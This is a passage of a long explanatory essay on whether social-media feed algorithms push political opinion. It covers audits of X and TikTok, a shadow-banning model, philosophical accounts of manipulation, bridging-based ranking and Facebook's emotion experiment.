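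The code Twitter published in March 2023 contained labels marking whether an author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk. Efstratiou and colleagues think the company probably used these labels for testing and monitoring, but Leibniz-HBI describes earlier code that explicitly favoured Musk's posts. A label used only to measure how changes to the algorithm affect Musk's reach would not rank his posts higher, though it would be a reason to ask what the company did when his reach fell.

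### Posts that clash with users' values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case that engagement is the cause. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X installed a browser extension that collected both of their feeds. They also answered questions about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model identified the values expressed in each post, and the researchers checked which posts from followed accounts the algorithm was more likely to promote.

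They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Compared with users' stated values | All users | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from the accounts they followed | 0.30 | About the same | About the same |
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
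| Posts they reposted | – | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | – | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed and reposted accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that didn't. Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies cause this mismatch. Democrats on X come across many posts they object to and reply to some of them. The system treats a reply as a strong sign of interest, so it shows them more posts of the same kind.

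The study measured clashes of values, not anger, although Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the result as an algorithm that mistakes outrage for interest. Milli and colleagues did find that the political posts Twitter's algorithm chose tended to be angrier, and that users were less likely to prefer them.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on little data. The researchers had 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. If that percentage refers to the same data, the argument about replies depends on roughly 65 of them. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the mechanism experimentally.

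The gap between the parties doesn't rule out a deliberate push either. If X had decided to promote conservative values, its feed would also clash more with Democrats' values than with Republicans'. Repeating the study could help separate the two explanations, because X published a lower reply weight in August 2026. If replies cause the clash, it should now be smaller, particularly among Democrats. A push unrelated to replies would leave it much as it was.

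### What published code can reveal

X released more of its code in August 2026, including the parts that can limit a post's visibility. It also began testing a tool that shows users any visibility-limiting labels on their own accounts or posts, according to *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026). The company said it wanted people to be able to judge "whether a platform is limiting their reach, whether the system is fair".

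Outsiders can spot a crude push in published code. If a line multiplied the score of every post supporting one party by 1.25, someone would probably find it.

The code reveals much less about what a feed shows in practice. The probabilities come from a model trained on users' past behaviour, and a one-sided pattern in that behaviour need not appear in the code. Duskin and colleagues add that recommendations depend on a vast network of connections between users, most of which outsiders can't see. A published copy also doesn't prove that the company runs the same program. So outsiders still have to compare real feeds, however much code X releases.

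### TikTok in 2024

TikTok has published no equivalent for the main audit to use, so the auditors had to infer the system's behaviour from its recommendations. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues set up new accounts on separate phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, most accounts played up to 400 videos favouring one party. For the next six days, they played whatever TikTok recommended. Over 27 weeks, 323 successful runs produced more than 280,000 recommendations.

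Accounts that had started with Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than the Democratic accounts did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the other side. Most of that difference came from videos criticising the account's own party, which made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts but only 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts. Videos praising the opposing party were about equally rare for both groups.

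The auditors then tested whether engagement could explain the tilt. They built 48 models that recommended videos using only public metrics such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts. The actual tilt was substantially larger than these models predicted.

This comes closer to ruling out engagement as the explanation than the X audits do, but TikTok also has private measures of engagement. If people watched attacks on Democrats for longer without liking or commenting on them, the recommender could respond to this and the 48 models wouldn't capture it. The two parties' starting videos also came from different kinds of channels. Eight of the twelve Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators, whose audiences may have different tastes. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that their data can't identify the mechanism.

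The audit also covers only accounts in their first week, with a stated age of 22 to 24. It could classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of all recommendations. It describes the recommender of 2024, so a change in control of the system or a retrained model would require a new audit. That may be hard to carry out, because TikTok became better at detecting automated accounts after 11 November 2024 and the researchers could collect no more data.

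The method doesn't seem to predetermine the direction of the tilt. The same team had earlier found that YouTube's political recommendations in the United States leaned left, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*.

### The complaint from conservatives

Many American conservatives believe that platforms favour Democrats. Their main complaint about Twitter was shadow banning, or reducing the visibility of someone's posts without telling them. Under the second Trump administration, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into whether technology companies had censored conservatives.

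*Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020) reports that platforms acknowledged moderating posts automatically but denied shadow banning. It used data on millions of Twitter users to test whether the denial was plausible. Musk later said his company would not shadow ban users, although he had announced a policy of "freedom of speech, but not freedom of reach".

Evidence that a platform restricts more conservatives than liberals would not prove that it pushes opinion in one direction, for the same reason that extra exposure for conservatives doesn't. Efstratiou and colleagues cite research suggesting that the two sides break platforms' rules at different rates, so a neutral rule could affect them unequally. A platform could also restrict both sides equally and still push opinion in one direction.

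### A push that looks even-handed

Chen and Zaman (2024), in *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning*, showed how this could work. In their model, a platform adds no posts and only hides some of those that users would have seen. Person $i$'s opinion $\theta_i$ changes according to

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \sum_j \lambda_{ji}\,(1-u_{ji})\,f(\theta_j-\theta_i).$$

Here $\lambda_{ji}$ is the rate at which $j$'s posts would normally reach $i$, and $u_{ji}$ is the share of them that the platform hides. The function $f$ gives the effect of one post, which moves the reader slightly towards the author's opinion, within the limits of bounded confidence.

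A platform that wants to raise the average opinion should hide a post from readers whose opinions are higher than the author's, since it would pull their opinions down, and leave it visible to readers whose opinions are lower, since it would pull theirs up. Because this depends on the author's position relative to each reader, the platform will often hide posts by people on the side it favours.

Seven residents of the town with the high-street dispute can illustrate this. Each has an opinion on a scale from 0 (firmly against closure) to 10 (firmly for it). Ben (4) and Ana (6) follow each other, as do Cara (6) and Dev (8). Three more opponents, all at 3, follow only one another. Everyone posts equally often, and each post a person reads moves their opinion the same small fraction of the way towards the poster's. The platform hides Ben's posts from Ana, and Cara's posts from Dev.

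| | Start | Long run, nothing hidden | Long run, two people's posts hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Ana | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Cara | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Dev | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Three other opponents | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Average | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Residents in favour of closure | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The platform has restricted one opponent, Ben, and one supporter, Cara. That is a quarter of the opponents and a third of the supporters, so the policy appears slightly biased *against* closure, even though it turns a minority for closure into a majority.

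Chen and Zaman found the same thing in larger simulations based on real Twitter networks, each with 30,000 users. In one, the platform tried to shift opinion towards Trump during the 2016 election. It could hide an average of at most 5% of posts across all the links between authors and followers. After a simulated year, the average opinion was 9% higher than without hiding. But on the first day, the platform restricted Republicans at a slightly higher rate than Democrats. In a simulation of France's *gilets jaunes* (yellow vest) protests, the platform pushed opinion in the movement's favour while restricting its supporters at nearly three times the rate of its opponents.

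The policy looks so fair partly because Chen and Zaman treat a user as restricted if even one follower misses some of her posts, so someone hidden from one follower counts the same as someone hidden from thousands. An auditor who counted how many followers each user was hidden from might notice more unfairness. The model requires the platform to know everyone's opinion, and it leaves out anchors, which would limit how far users' opinions moved. Because the platform only removes posts, it can't push anyone beyond the most extreme opinion already present.

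### What an auditor would need

A list of restricted accounts would not reveal this policy. In the example, X's new tool might show Ben and Cara that labels limited their posts, but an auditor who combined their reports would find one restricted person on each side. If the platform hid posts from particular readers without labels, the tool might show nothing.

To see who missed whose posts, the auditor would need to record, for each pair of author and follower, which posts the author wrote, which of them reached the follower's feed, and where both people stood on the issue. She could then compare links where the author's opinion is higher than the follower's with links where it is lower. In the example, the author's opinion is lower in both hidden links.

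Such a bias could be visible even in a modest sample. Suppose 100 volunteers each follow 200 accounts, half with higher opinions than their own and half with lower ones, which gives 10,000 links of each kind. Over a week, ordinary ranking leaves out half of the accounts, regardless of opinion. If the platform also blocks 5% of all links, choosing only links to accounts with lower opinions, about 55% of the links to those accounts will carry no posts, compared with 50% of the others. If the links were independent, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.4 points. Links that share a reader aren't fully independent, so a careful auditor would recruit more people.

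The browser extensions in the X audits already collect some of this information, because they record both feeds for the same reader. But the platform supplies the chronological feed too, and could hide the same posts there. Recruiting authors as well as their followers would solve that problem, since the authors could list everything they posted.

A gap between the two kinds of link could still come from engagement, if people react less to posts that are milder than their own views. To check, the auditor would need the platform's predicted probabilities for the missing posts, to compare posts with equal scores. Only the company has those, and it might release them only if the law required it. Evidence of intent would also have to come from inside the company. In Chen and Zaman's model, that evidence would be easy to recognise, because the platform has to give its software an explicit goal,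 such as "raise the average opinion" or "reduce the spread of opinions".

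## Whether pushing an opinion through a feed is manipulation

Suppose an investigator finds evidence that the platform in Ana's town is favouring one opinion on purpose. An internal instruction reserves two of every twenty places in the feed for posts that support closing the high street, until the town's referendum on the closure. Real residents wrote the posts, which are factually correct and often well argued. The platform has told nobody about the instruction.

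Philosophers would disagree about whether this is manipulation. Even if it isn't, it may be wrong because it gives the platform's owner more influence over the referendum than any voter has.

### Influence that people don't know about

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Someone who persuades you openly offers reasons or incentives, and someone who coerces you leaves you only one acceptable option. You know what is happening in both cases, but a manipulator affects your decision without your realising it.

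Nobody is aware of everything that affects them, so this definition needs a limit. Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden if it defeats assumptions that people can usually rely on. A smoker who sees a gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet can guess roughly who put it there and why. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the photographs, hoping that smokers would take up drinking, the public could rightly feel manipulated.

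Ana assumes that she sees posts because she follows their authors or because the software expects them to interest her. Two of tonight's posts are there for another reason, so the push is manipulation by this definition, even though the posts are true. In one of Susser and colleagues' examples, you plan an evening of drinking that you know you should skip. Without mentioning their plan, your friends share accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues conclude that your friends have manipulated you, although you agree with the outcome.

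That seems harsh on the friends. People often share an article in the hope of changing someone's mind, and few of them announce it. Susser and colleagues can reply that some manipulation is worse than others, and they worry more when it targets a particular person's weaknesses. The platform exploits one weakness, since readers rarely think about the posts they haven't seen, but it treats all its users alike.

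They also require intent, so the rightward tilts that auditors found on X and TikTok would not count as manipulation unless someone at the company had meant to influence users covertly.

### Influence that interferes with reasoning

Another group of theories focuses on how the influence affects a person's thinking. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes several.

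The strictest version counts only influences that bypass reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Ana reads the posts and thinks about them, so the push would not qualify. But neither would guilt trips or most other things people call manipulation. A looser version counts every non-rational influence, which is too broad because it includes dressing smartly for a job interview.

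More plausible versions say that a manipulator makes someone's reasoning *worse*. Noggle's early account lists ways to do this, such as causing false beliefs, unsuitable emotions or too much attention to something unimportant. The two posts might give Ana a false belief about her neighbours. Without them, four of the ten posts she sees about the high street support closure. With them, six of twelve do. If she treats her feed as a rough poll of the town, her estimate of support rises from 40% to 50%, even though no post is false.

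Whether the push is manipulation then depends on how it works. If Ana changes her mind because a post points out that ambulances could still use the street, she has responded to a good reason, but if she does so because everybody suddenly seems to favour closure, as people do in the voter model, the platform has misled her. Yet if the town is evenly split and Ana follows mostly opponents, the altered feed could give her a more accurate picture of the town's opinion than the original.

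Philosophers who hold this kind of view also disagree about whose standards to apply. Some say that manipulators must try to give people beliefs or reasons that the manipulators themselves consider bad. On that view, an owner who sincerely thought that closure deserved more attention would not be manipulating people. Others say that the beliefs or reasons must actually be bad, so a sincere owner could still be manipulating people.

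### Indifference to reasons

The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, looks instead at how the influencer chooses a method. On his account, an action is manipulative if it meets two conditions:

- The influencer aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a particular method.
- The influencer disregards whether that method will reveal to the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

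Klenk first called this carelessness but switched to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because the earlier word suggested that manipulators were lazy, when many scheme with great care.

If the platform tests hundreds of posts and inserts whichever two win the most votes for closure, it is acting manipulatively. This is true even if those posts contain excellent arguments, because the platform would have used bad arguments just as readily. If an editor instead picks posts because they explain the case for closure clearly, the same two posts could appear in the same places without any manipulation.

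Klenk rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden. One of his examples is Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to provoke her but still ends up resenting the media and the left. He also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, whether an act was manipulative would depend on whether the target noticed it. That might encourage governments to train users to be more suspicious when they should be restraining the manipulators.

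But some one-sided pushes seem to pass Klenk's test, which depends only on whether the influencer cares about revealing reasons *for* the desired view. A platform could select the best arguments for closure, remove the best arguments against it, and still pass. Susser and colleagues would object to the secrecy, and the push would count as manipulation under theories about worse reasoning because Ana is weighing a distorted set of arguments.

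| What the platform does | Hidden influence | Worse reasoning | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly inserts posts because they explain the case well | Manipulation | Manipulation only if the selection misleads | Not manipulation |
| Secretly inserts whichever posts win most votes | Manipulation | Manipulation only if the posts or the selection mislead | Manipulation |
| Does the same but labels the posts and explains why they are there | Not manipulation | Manipulation only if they still mislead | Manipulation |
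| Ranks for engagement, which happens to help one side | Not manipulation | Depends on whether manipulation requires intent | Not manipulation of views on closure |

The last row becomes harder to judge as companies leave more decisions to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content and keeps whatever makes people more likely to vote for a candidate. Because nobody chose the methods it discovers, some philosophers would call the result only "manipulation-like". Others would attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. The second view fits this case better, because someone at the company still had to choose votes as the target.

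### The autonomy objection

*Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (Collins, 2018) quotes an essay in which the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch raise a broader objection to nudges. They distinguish freedom, the options a person has, from autonomy, the control she has over her own evaluations and deliberation. A nudge barely changes people's options, but when it influences them by something other than rational persuasion, their choices partly reflect its designer's tactics.

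For this reason, they think a nudge can be more troubling than a law. A driver who wears a seat belt to avoid a fine has still made a choice, although the law has limited her options. Someone who brushes his teeth because of an effective subliminal message has lost some control over how he chooses. Gingerich (2015) quotes their conclusion that nudges, to the extent that they are attempts to undermine this control, are "prima facie as threatening to liberty, broadly understood, as is overt coercion".

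The objection applies only partly to the feed. Hausman and Welch exempt rational persuasion, which includes a well-argued post about the high street. But Ana can't evaluate the *selection*, because she doesn't know that someone made it to change her vote. Hausman and Welch also grant that an attempt at rational persuasion may succeed because of a warm smile rather than a sound argument. They still see a large difference between trying to convince people with facts and valid arguments, and exploiting their inattention.

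The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy is the main issue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make their own choices, and that some manipulation, as in courtship, is harmless or even valuable. *The Ethics of Nudging* adds that some nudges promote autonomy by letting people spend their limited time and attention on what matters most to them. A recommender that finds the twenty posts Ana would most want to read could do this. But this defence doesn't cover the two posts for closure, which are in her feed because of the platform's priorities.

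### When the push adapts to each person

So far, everyone in town gets the same kind of push. Yeung thinks the problem is worse when software tailors a nudge to each person and keeps revising it. She compares such nudges to Google Maps, which reroutes a driver who ignores its directions. The software learns from both the person's reactions and patterns across the population.

In the referendum, if Ana scrolled past two posts about air quality, the platform might show her one about children's safety the next day. If that held her attention, the platform could try it on people like her. Ana could no longer resist the push by ignoring a post, because that would help the platform choose the next one.

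Personalisation also makes the push harder to discover. If everybody saw the same two posts, residents could notice the pattern by comparing feeds. But if Ana sees a post about safety and her neighbour Ben sees one about trade, neither has much reason to suspect a campaign. The platform could even appeal to incompatible hopes, showing shopkeepers a post from a resident who wants deliveries to continue and cyclists a post from another who wants every van gone.

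Tailoring a message isn't wrong in itself. A good canvasser also talks to parents about safety and to shopkeepers about trade. But people can see who the canvasser is, ask which side she is on and argue back. The residents can reply to the people who wrote the posts, but not to the campaign that chose them. The writers may not know that the platform is using them.

Yeung calls this kind of influence "extraordinarily strong", which goes further than the evidence from feeds supports. X's algorithm, which ranks posts separately for each user, moved opinions by only 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks. Nobody has published an experiment with a feed that personalised its posts specifically to change users' minds about an issue. Such a feed may have a larger effect, but this is a guess.

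### One owner and one vote

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain coined the term "digital gerrymandering" for a platform's use of its data to influence how people vote. (The "information gerrymandering" in the voting game referred to how polls were arranged among players.) Yeung reports that Zittrain found digital gerrymandering clearly wrong but struggled to explain why, suggesting it might be an "abuse of a powerful platform".

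Political equality is a better explanation. Suppose the town has 10,000 voters, of whom 4,950 support closure and 5,050 oppose it. Because of the push, 100 opponents, or 1% of voters, change sides, and closure wins by 5,050 to 4,950. Suppose also that all 100 were responding to a good argument and would be grateful to have read it. None of them has a complaint about how they were treated, but the result still depended on what the owner wanted. If the owner had opposed closure, the same feed could have protected the majority against it.

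A campaigner who persuaded 100 people on their doorsteps would have had the same effect, but opponents could knock on the same doors. The platform's owner controls where opponents would reply and can decide how many people see the reply.

This objection applies even without manipulation. The Facebook turnout experiments suggest that a platform might swing a close vote by reminding only one side's supporters to vote. Each reminder could be honest, useful and open about its purpose, and everyone who received one would have a fair chance to act on it. The platform would still have given one side an advantage that the other could not match.

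Susser and colleagues also argue that hidden influence matters more in politics than in shopping. A manipulative advert that persuades Ana to buy an ugly lamp affects her, but a manipulative feed that changes the result of a referendum affects everyone, including people who have never used the platform.

### The case for letting platforms take sides

A defender of the platform can first point out that a feed holds more posts than anyone will read, so somebody or something has to choose which ones to show. Every way of choosing favours someone. A chronological feed favours people who post often, and an engagement-based one favours people who provoke reactions. Hausman and Welch themselves accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible when it is unavoidable.

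The defender can then say that it would be odd to allow only accidental bias. If the platform may leave angry posts at the top of every feed when they happen to help the opponents of closure, it seems strange to forbid it from promoting two calm, accurate posts for the other side. Newspapers have always chosen their front pages and endorsed candidates, and most people regard this as part of a free press. Ana still sees eighteen other posts, and she can disagree with the two extra ones, look for the arguments against closure, or leave the platform.

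The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with an example to the claim that influence is unavoidable. Jones is riding a crowded underground train to a job interview, and passengers can't help bumping into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse him.

The example shows that inevitability isn't a sufficient defence, but not that every deliberate choice is wrong, since a passenger may also deliberately shift to let someone sit down. A platform has to choose an order, but it doesn't have to rank a post higher because of its position on the referendum. It could rank by relevance or accuracy and apply the same standard to both sides. The owner would then not be choosing which side to help, though the feed might still help one more than the other.

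This matters more at the scale of a platform. The town's residents may each have biases, but many of those biases point in different directions, whereas one instruction at a platform that everyone uses moves every feed in the same direction. Personalisation adds to the concern because the platform can keep looking for whatever works on those who have resisted so far.

Newspapers resemble the platform more than critics sometimes allow. A national newspaper can also reach millions of people, and in some towns only one paper covers local politics, so scale and a lack of rivals are reasons to worry about some newspapers too. But a newspaper that backs closure usually says so in an editorial. Everyone who buys that edition gets the same front page, and opponents can quote it and respond. The platform makes its case through other residents' posts, so it looks as if people in the town are changing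 their minds unprompted.

A closer comparison would be a newspaper that claimed to print a fair selection of readers' letters, secretly gave extra space to letters for closure, and printed a different selection for each household. Few people would defend that as ordinary editorial freedom. If the platform instead endorsed closure publicly and showed everyone the same labelled posts, it would act much more like a traditional newspaper. The remaining objection would be to the size of its audience and the lack of a rival.

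The push isn't coercion, mainly because Ana is free to disagree. That freedom protects her less well against a selection she doesn't know about. She can reject an argument for closure, but she can't correct for how many such arguments she sees unless she knows that someone has changed the number.

Leaving the platform may not help her much either. She would lose touch with neighbours who stayed, and there may be no other site where the town discusses the referendum. Even if leaving were easy and she no longer saw the push, it would still reach everyone else, and she would have to live with the result of the vote. The defence would be more convincing if the town had several popular platforms with different owners. In the plain copying model, two equally strong pushes in opposite directions keep opinion evenly divided, whereas a single unopposed push wins.

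### A push that moves opinion by one point

Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept", meaning that nobody has manipulated Ana unless the attempt has affected her decision-making. Her vote doesn't have to change. If she weighs the two posts carefully and votes against closure as she always intended, the platform has still interfered with how she reached her decision. If she scrolls past without noticing them, the platform has only attempted to manipulate her.

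An outsider could hardly sort 10,000 voters in this way, so Susser and colleagues focus on manipulative *practices*, which they define as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. On Klenk's account, too, the action is manipulative because of what the platform does, whether or not it works. On either view, a company can act badly towards all 10,000 voters even if it changes only 100 votes, or none. Likewise, deploying the covert chatbot that moved opinion on basic income by about one point would still be wrong if its true effect were zero.

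The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some *other* right. A defender of the platform could then ask which right a slightly altered feed infringes. It might infringe a right not to be deceived, if the platform has led users to believe that it doesn't take sides. It might also infringe a right to an equal say in the referendum, but this depends on the size of the effect, since a shift of one point can decide a close vote but not a lopsided one.

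However, the platform may not know how close the vote will be. An owner who can add a percentage point to the side he prefers has an advantage in every referendum, even if that advantage decides only a few. A small effect still makes the wrong less serious, and so easier for a good enough purpose to outweigh.

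## When a good aim, consent or disclosure could justify the push

The owner of the platform in Ana's town could defend the two inserted posts by saying that closing the high street would save lives, that residents accepted the platform's terms when they joined, or that every inserted post now carries a label. Consent and labels could answer the complaint that the platform misled Ana, but they would not give opponents of closure the same access to her feed. The appeal to a good aim raises a different problem, because the owner decides which aims are good.

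### Which aims could justify a push

A platform that promotes vaccination during a measles outbreak can point to strong evidence that the vaccine prevents a serious disease. Most parents already want to protect their children, so the push comes close to meeting Thaler and Sunstein's standard that a nudge should leave people better off by their own judgement. But this defence covers only posts about whether the vaccine works. Compulsory vaccination is partly a question about liberty, and well-informed people disagree about it.

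Promoting accurate news is also fairly easy to defend, because both sides of most disputes say they want accuracy. But somebody has to choose the outlets, and a list of reliable outlets that mostly lean one way would push opinion that way even if every article were true.

Promoting a candidate is much harder to justify. The owner may sincerely believe that the candidate would govern better, but the rival's supporters believe the same about theirs, and the election exists to settle that disagreement. A reasonable test is whether the platform could defend its rule to the people it disadvantages without assuming that they are wrong. A rule of promoting what the medical evidence supports might pass, but a rule of promoting the better candidate fails because it assumes that the rival's supporters are wrong.

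### Ranking by agreement across a divide

Reducing hostility between parties seems to be an aim that could justify the push, because it favours neither of them. The best-known method is bridging-based ranking, which ranks posts higher when people on both sides of a political divide approve of them. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, describe its goal as greater mutual understanding and trust, which would make room for productive conflict as well as cooperation.

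X uses bridging in Community Notes, where volunteers write notes on posts that might mislead people and rate each other's notes. In its basic form, the system predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating and $i_u$ is how generously the rater scores notes in general. The product $f_u f_n$ is high when the rater and the note lean the same way. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint, and X displays notes whose $i_n$ is high enough. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) explains this as separating agreement with a note's politics from its broader helpfulness.

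A simpler version with invented numbers shows how bridging could change a feed. Suppose 40 of every 100 residents support closing the high street and 60 oppose it. The platform can rank posts by total approvals, or by the approval rate in whichever camp likes the post less.

| Post | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Total approvals | Lower approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Closure will save lives" | 90% | 10% | 42 | 10% |
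| "Closure will ruin the shops" | 5% | 85% | 53 | 5% |
| "Close it on Sundays as a trial" | 50% | 45% | 47 | 45% |
| "Newcomers cause all our traffic" | 50% | 50% | 50 | 50% |

Ranking by approvals puts the post about shops first, while bridging puts it last and moves the Sunday trial up to second place. Bridging doesn't rank posts by their position on closure, but the result here favours a compromise, which anyone who wants no closure at all would consider a partial defeat. Bridging also puts a prejudiced post at the top, because the prejudice is common in both camps. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge this danger and suggest that platforms may need extra limits on what they bridge.

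### The case for bridging and the case against

The main argument for bridging is that ranking for engagement isn't neutral either, since it rewards people who provoke the other side. The Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good for Democracy* argues that bridging would also change the incentives of politicians and journalists, who now have to compete for attention in divisive feeds.

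Some evidence suggests that bridging works. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* reports that Meta began using "diverse engagement" to rank comments in 2021, after internal experiments in which it reduced polarising content and views of bullying comments. Community Notes switched from majority rule to bridging in March 2022, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that polarisation fell. But the bridging rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had only small effects on hostility between parties.

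Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, object to the goal of reducing polarisation. They argue that movements for equality often cause polarisation because they threaten the status of dominant groups. Black Lives Matter, for example, provoked a strong backlash among white Americans. A measure of polarisation treats the movement and the backlash as two poles that are too far apart, although only one is seeking equal rights. Kreiss and McGregor add that a platform that reduces emotional content can harm such movements, which rely on moral language to win support.

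*Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (Clyde, 2022) makes a similar argument about dissent in general. Clyde asks whether climate campaigners should have to soften alarming news to reach people, and writes that "sometimes extremes are good and necessary to move society forward".

Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging should make conflict more constructive, not remove it. A ranking formula may not achieve that aim. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues applied a simple form of bridging to 70 million web links shared on Facebook. The top links came from better sources, but the ranking could also push down links about controversial topics. A movement with a controversial cause would lose attention even if it expressed itself politely.

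Comparing posts only with others on the same topic would reduce this problem, as would reserving some places for minorities. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, test rules based on a principle called justified representation. If a platform selects $k$ posts for $n$ people, any group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve of the same post must include at least one person who approves of a selected post. With 10,000 residents and twenty places, the rule would protect any such group of at least 500. Satisfying one member is a weak requirement, so Hafid and colleagues also test a stricter version that spreads representation evenly across the selected posts. Their data came from an online deliberation platform, and a personalised feed would need a modified rule.

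Which divide a system tries to bridge also matters. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of Community Notes, found a second division among raters that the left–right model misses, which the paper tentatively interprets as trust in institutions. It also found that the smallest language communities lose notes because they have too few raters to bridge any divide.

Bridging is therefore a stance about how people should conduct politics, and it can affect which policies gain support. It is still easier to defend than the push for closure, because the owner doesn't choose the winner in advance. The objection about equality is strongest where one side is demanding basic rights, and much weaker in a dispute about parking or traffic.

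### Facebook's emotion experiment

Users might accept a push whose aim they share, but platforms have seldom asked them. The best-known dispute about this began in June 2014, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) published an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some friends' posts containing positive words from some of these users, and some containing negative words from others. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out each time a user loaded the feed.

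| Posts that Facebook reduced | Change in users' positive words | Change in users' negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 points |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points |

The largest of these effects is one word in a thousand, or about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers concluded that emotions spread through the feed, but they measured only the words people posted. Someone may write less cheerfully to match their friends' tone without feeling worse.

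Nobody asked these users whether they wanted to take part. The paper said they had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its ethics rules for human research didn't apply, because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes.

In July 2014, the journal published an expression of concern by its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma. He did not retract the paper, and he noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules for research on people. But he was concerned that the company's methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out.

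In their defence, the researchers argued that Facebook always filters the feed, that the experiment hid few posts, and that users could still find those posts on their friends' own pages, as Puschmann and Bozdag (2014) summarise in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*. Kramer also apologised for the distress the study had caused.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer offered a more general defence in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015). She argues that it is a mistake to be more suspicious of a company that randomly assigns users to two versions of a product than of one that gives everybody a single untested version. She calls this mistake the "A/B illusion". If Facebook may show everyone more cheerful posts without knowing the effect, it seems odd to condemn it for running an experiment to measure that effect.

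The public may not share this illusion as widely as she suggests. Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments* describes research by Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn in which people minded some hidden experiments but not others. The researchers argue that people dislike an experiment no more than the worst version of the product it tests.

Meyer's argument can justify testing a stance nudge only if the nudge itself is acceptable. If an owner has no right to favour closure in everyone's feed, testing it on a random half of the town doesn't give them that right.

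### Three kinds of consent

Accepting terms of service is the weakest kind of consent. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, whom Puschmann and Bozdag quote, says that informed consent requires at least a description of the research, its foreseeable risks, someone to contact and a way to opt out without penalty. Few people who tick a box to join a site could say what they have agreed to, and agreeing to "personalised content" doesn't include agreeing to a campaign about the high street.

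The platform could instead ask users about a specific push: "Until the referendum, two of every twenty posts will argue for closure. Do you want this?" Anyone who accepted would know what to expect and could hardly complain of being tricked. But most of those who accepted would probably support closure already. The push would then lose much of its effect, which suggests that a hidden push depends heavily on people not knowing about it.

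Individual consent also doesn't ensure political equality. Even if all 100 voters who reversed the referendum's result had agreed to receive the posts, Ben could still object that opponents of closure had no chance to offer voters their own posts. The platform could answer this objection by giving opponents the same two places on the same terms.

Letting users choose their own ranker goes further, because it takes the decision away from the platform's owner. ISD's *Understanding How Algorithmic Ranking Practices Affect Online Discourses and Assessing Proposed Alternatives* (2022) considers a market in middleware, meaning software from other companies that ranks a platform's posts. Bluesky is open to outside feeds, and researchers tested several there for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Northwestern University (2026) reports that chronological feeds and feeds designed to show a wider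 range of users contained less contentious material without spoiling people's experience. The researchers told participants in advance that their feeds might seem different, and promised to explain the feed afterwards and let them keep it.

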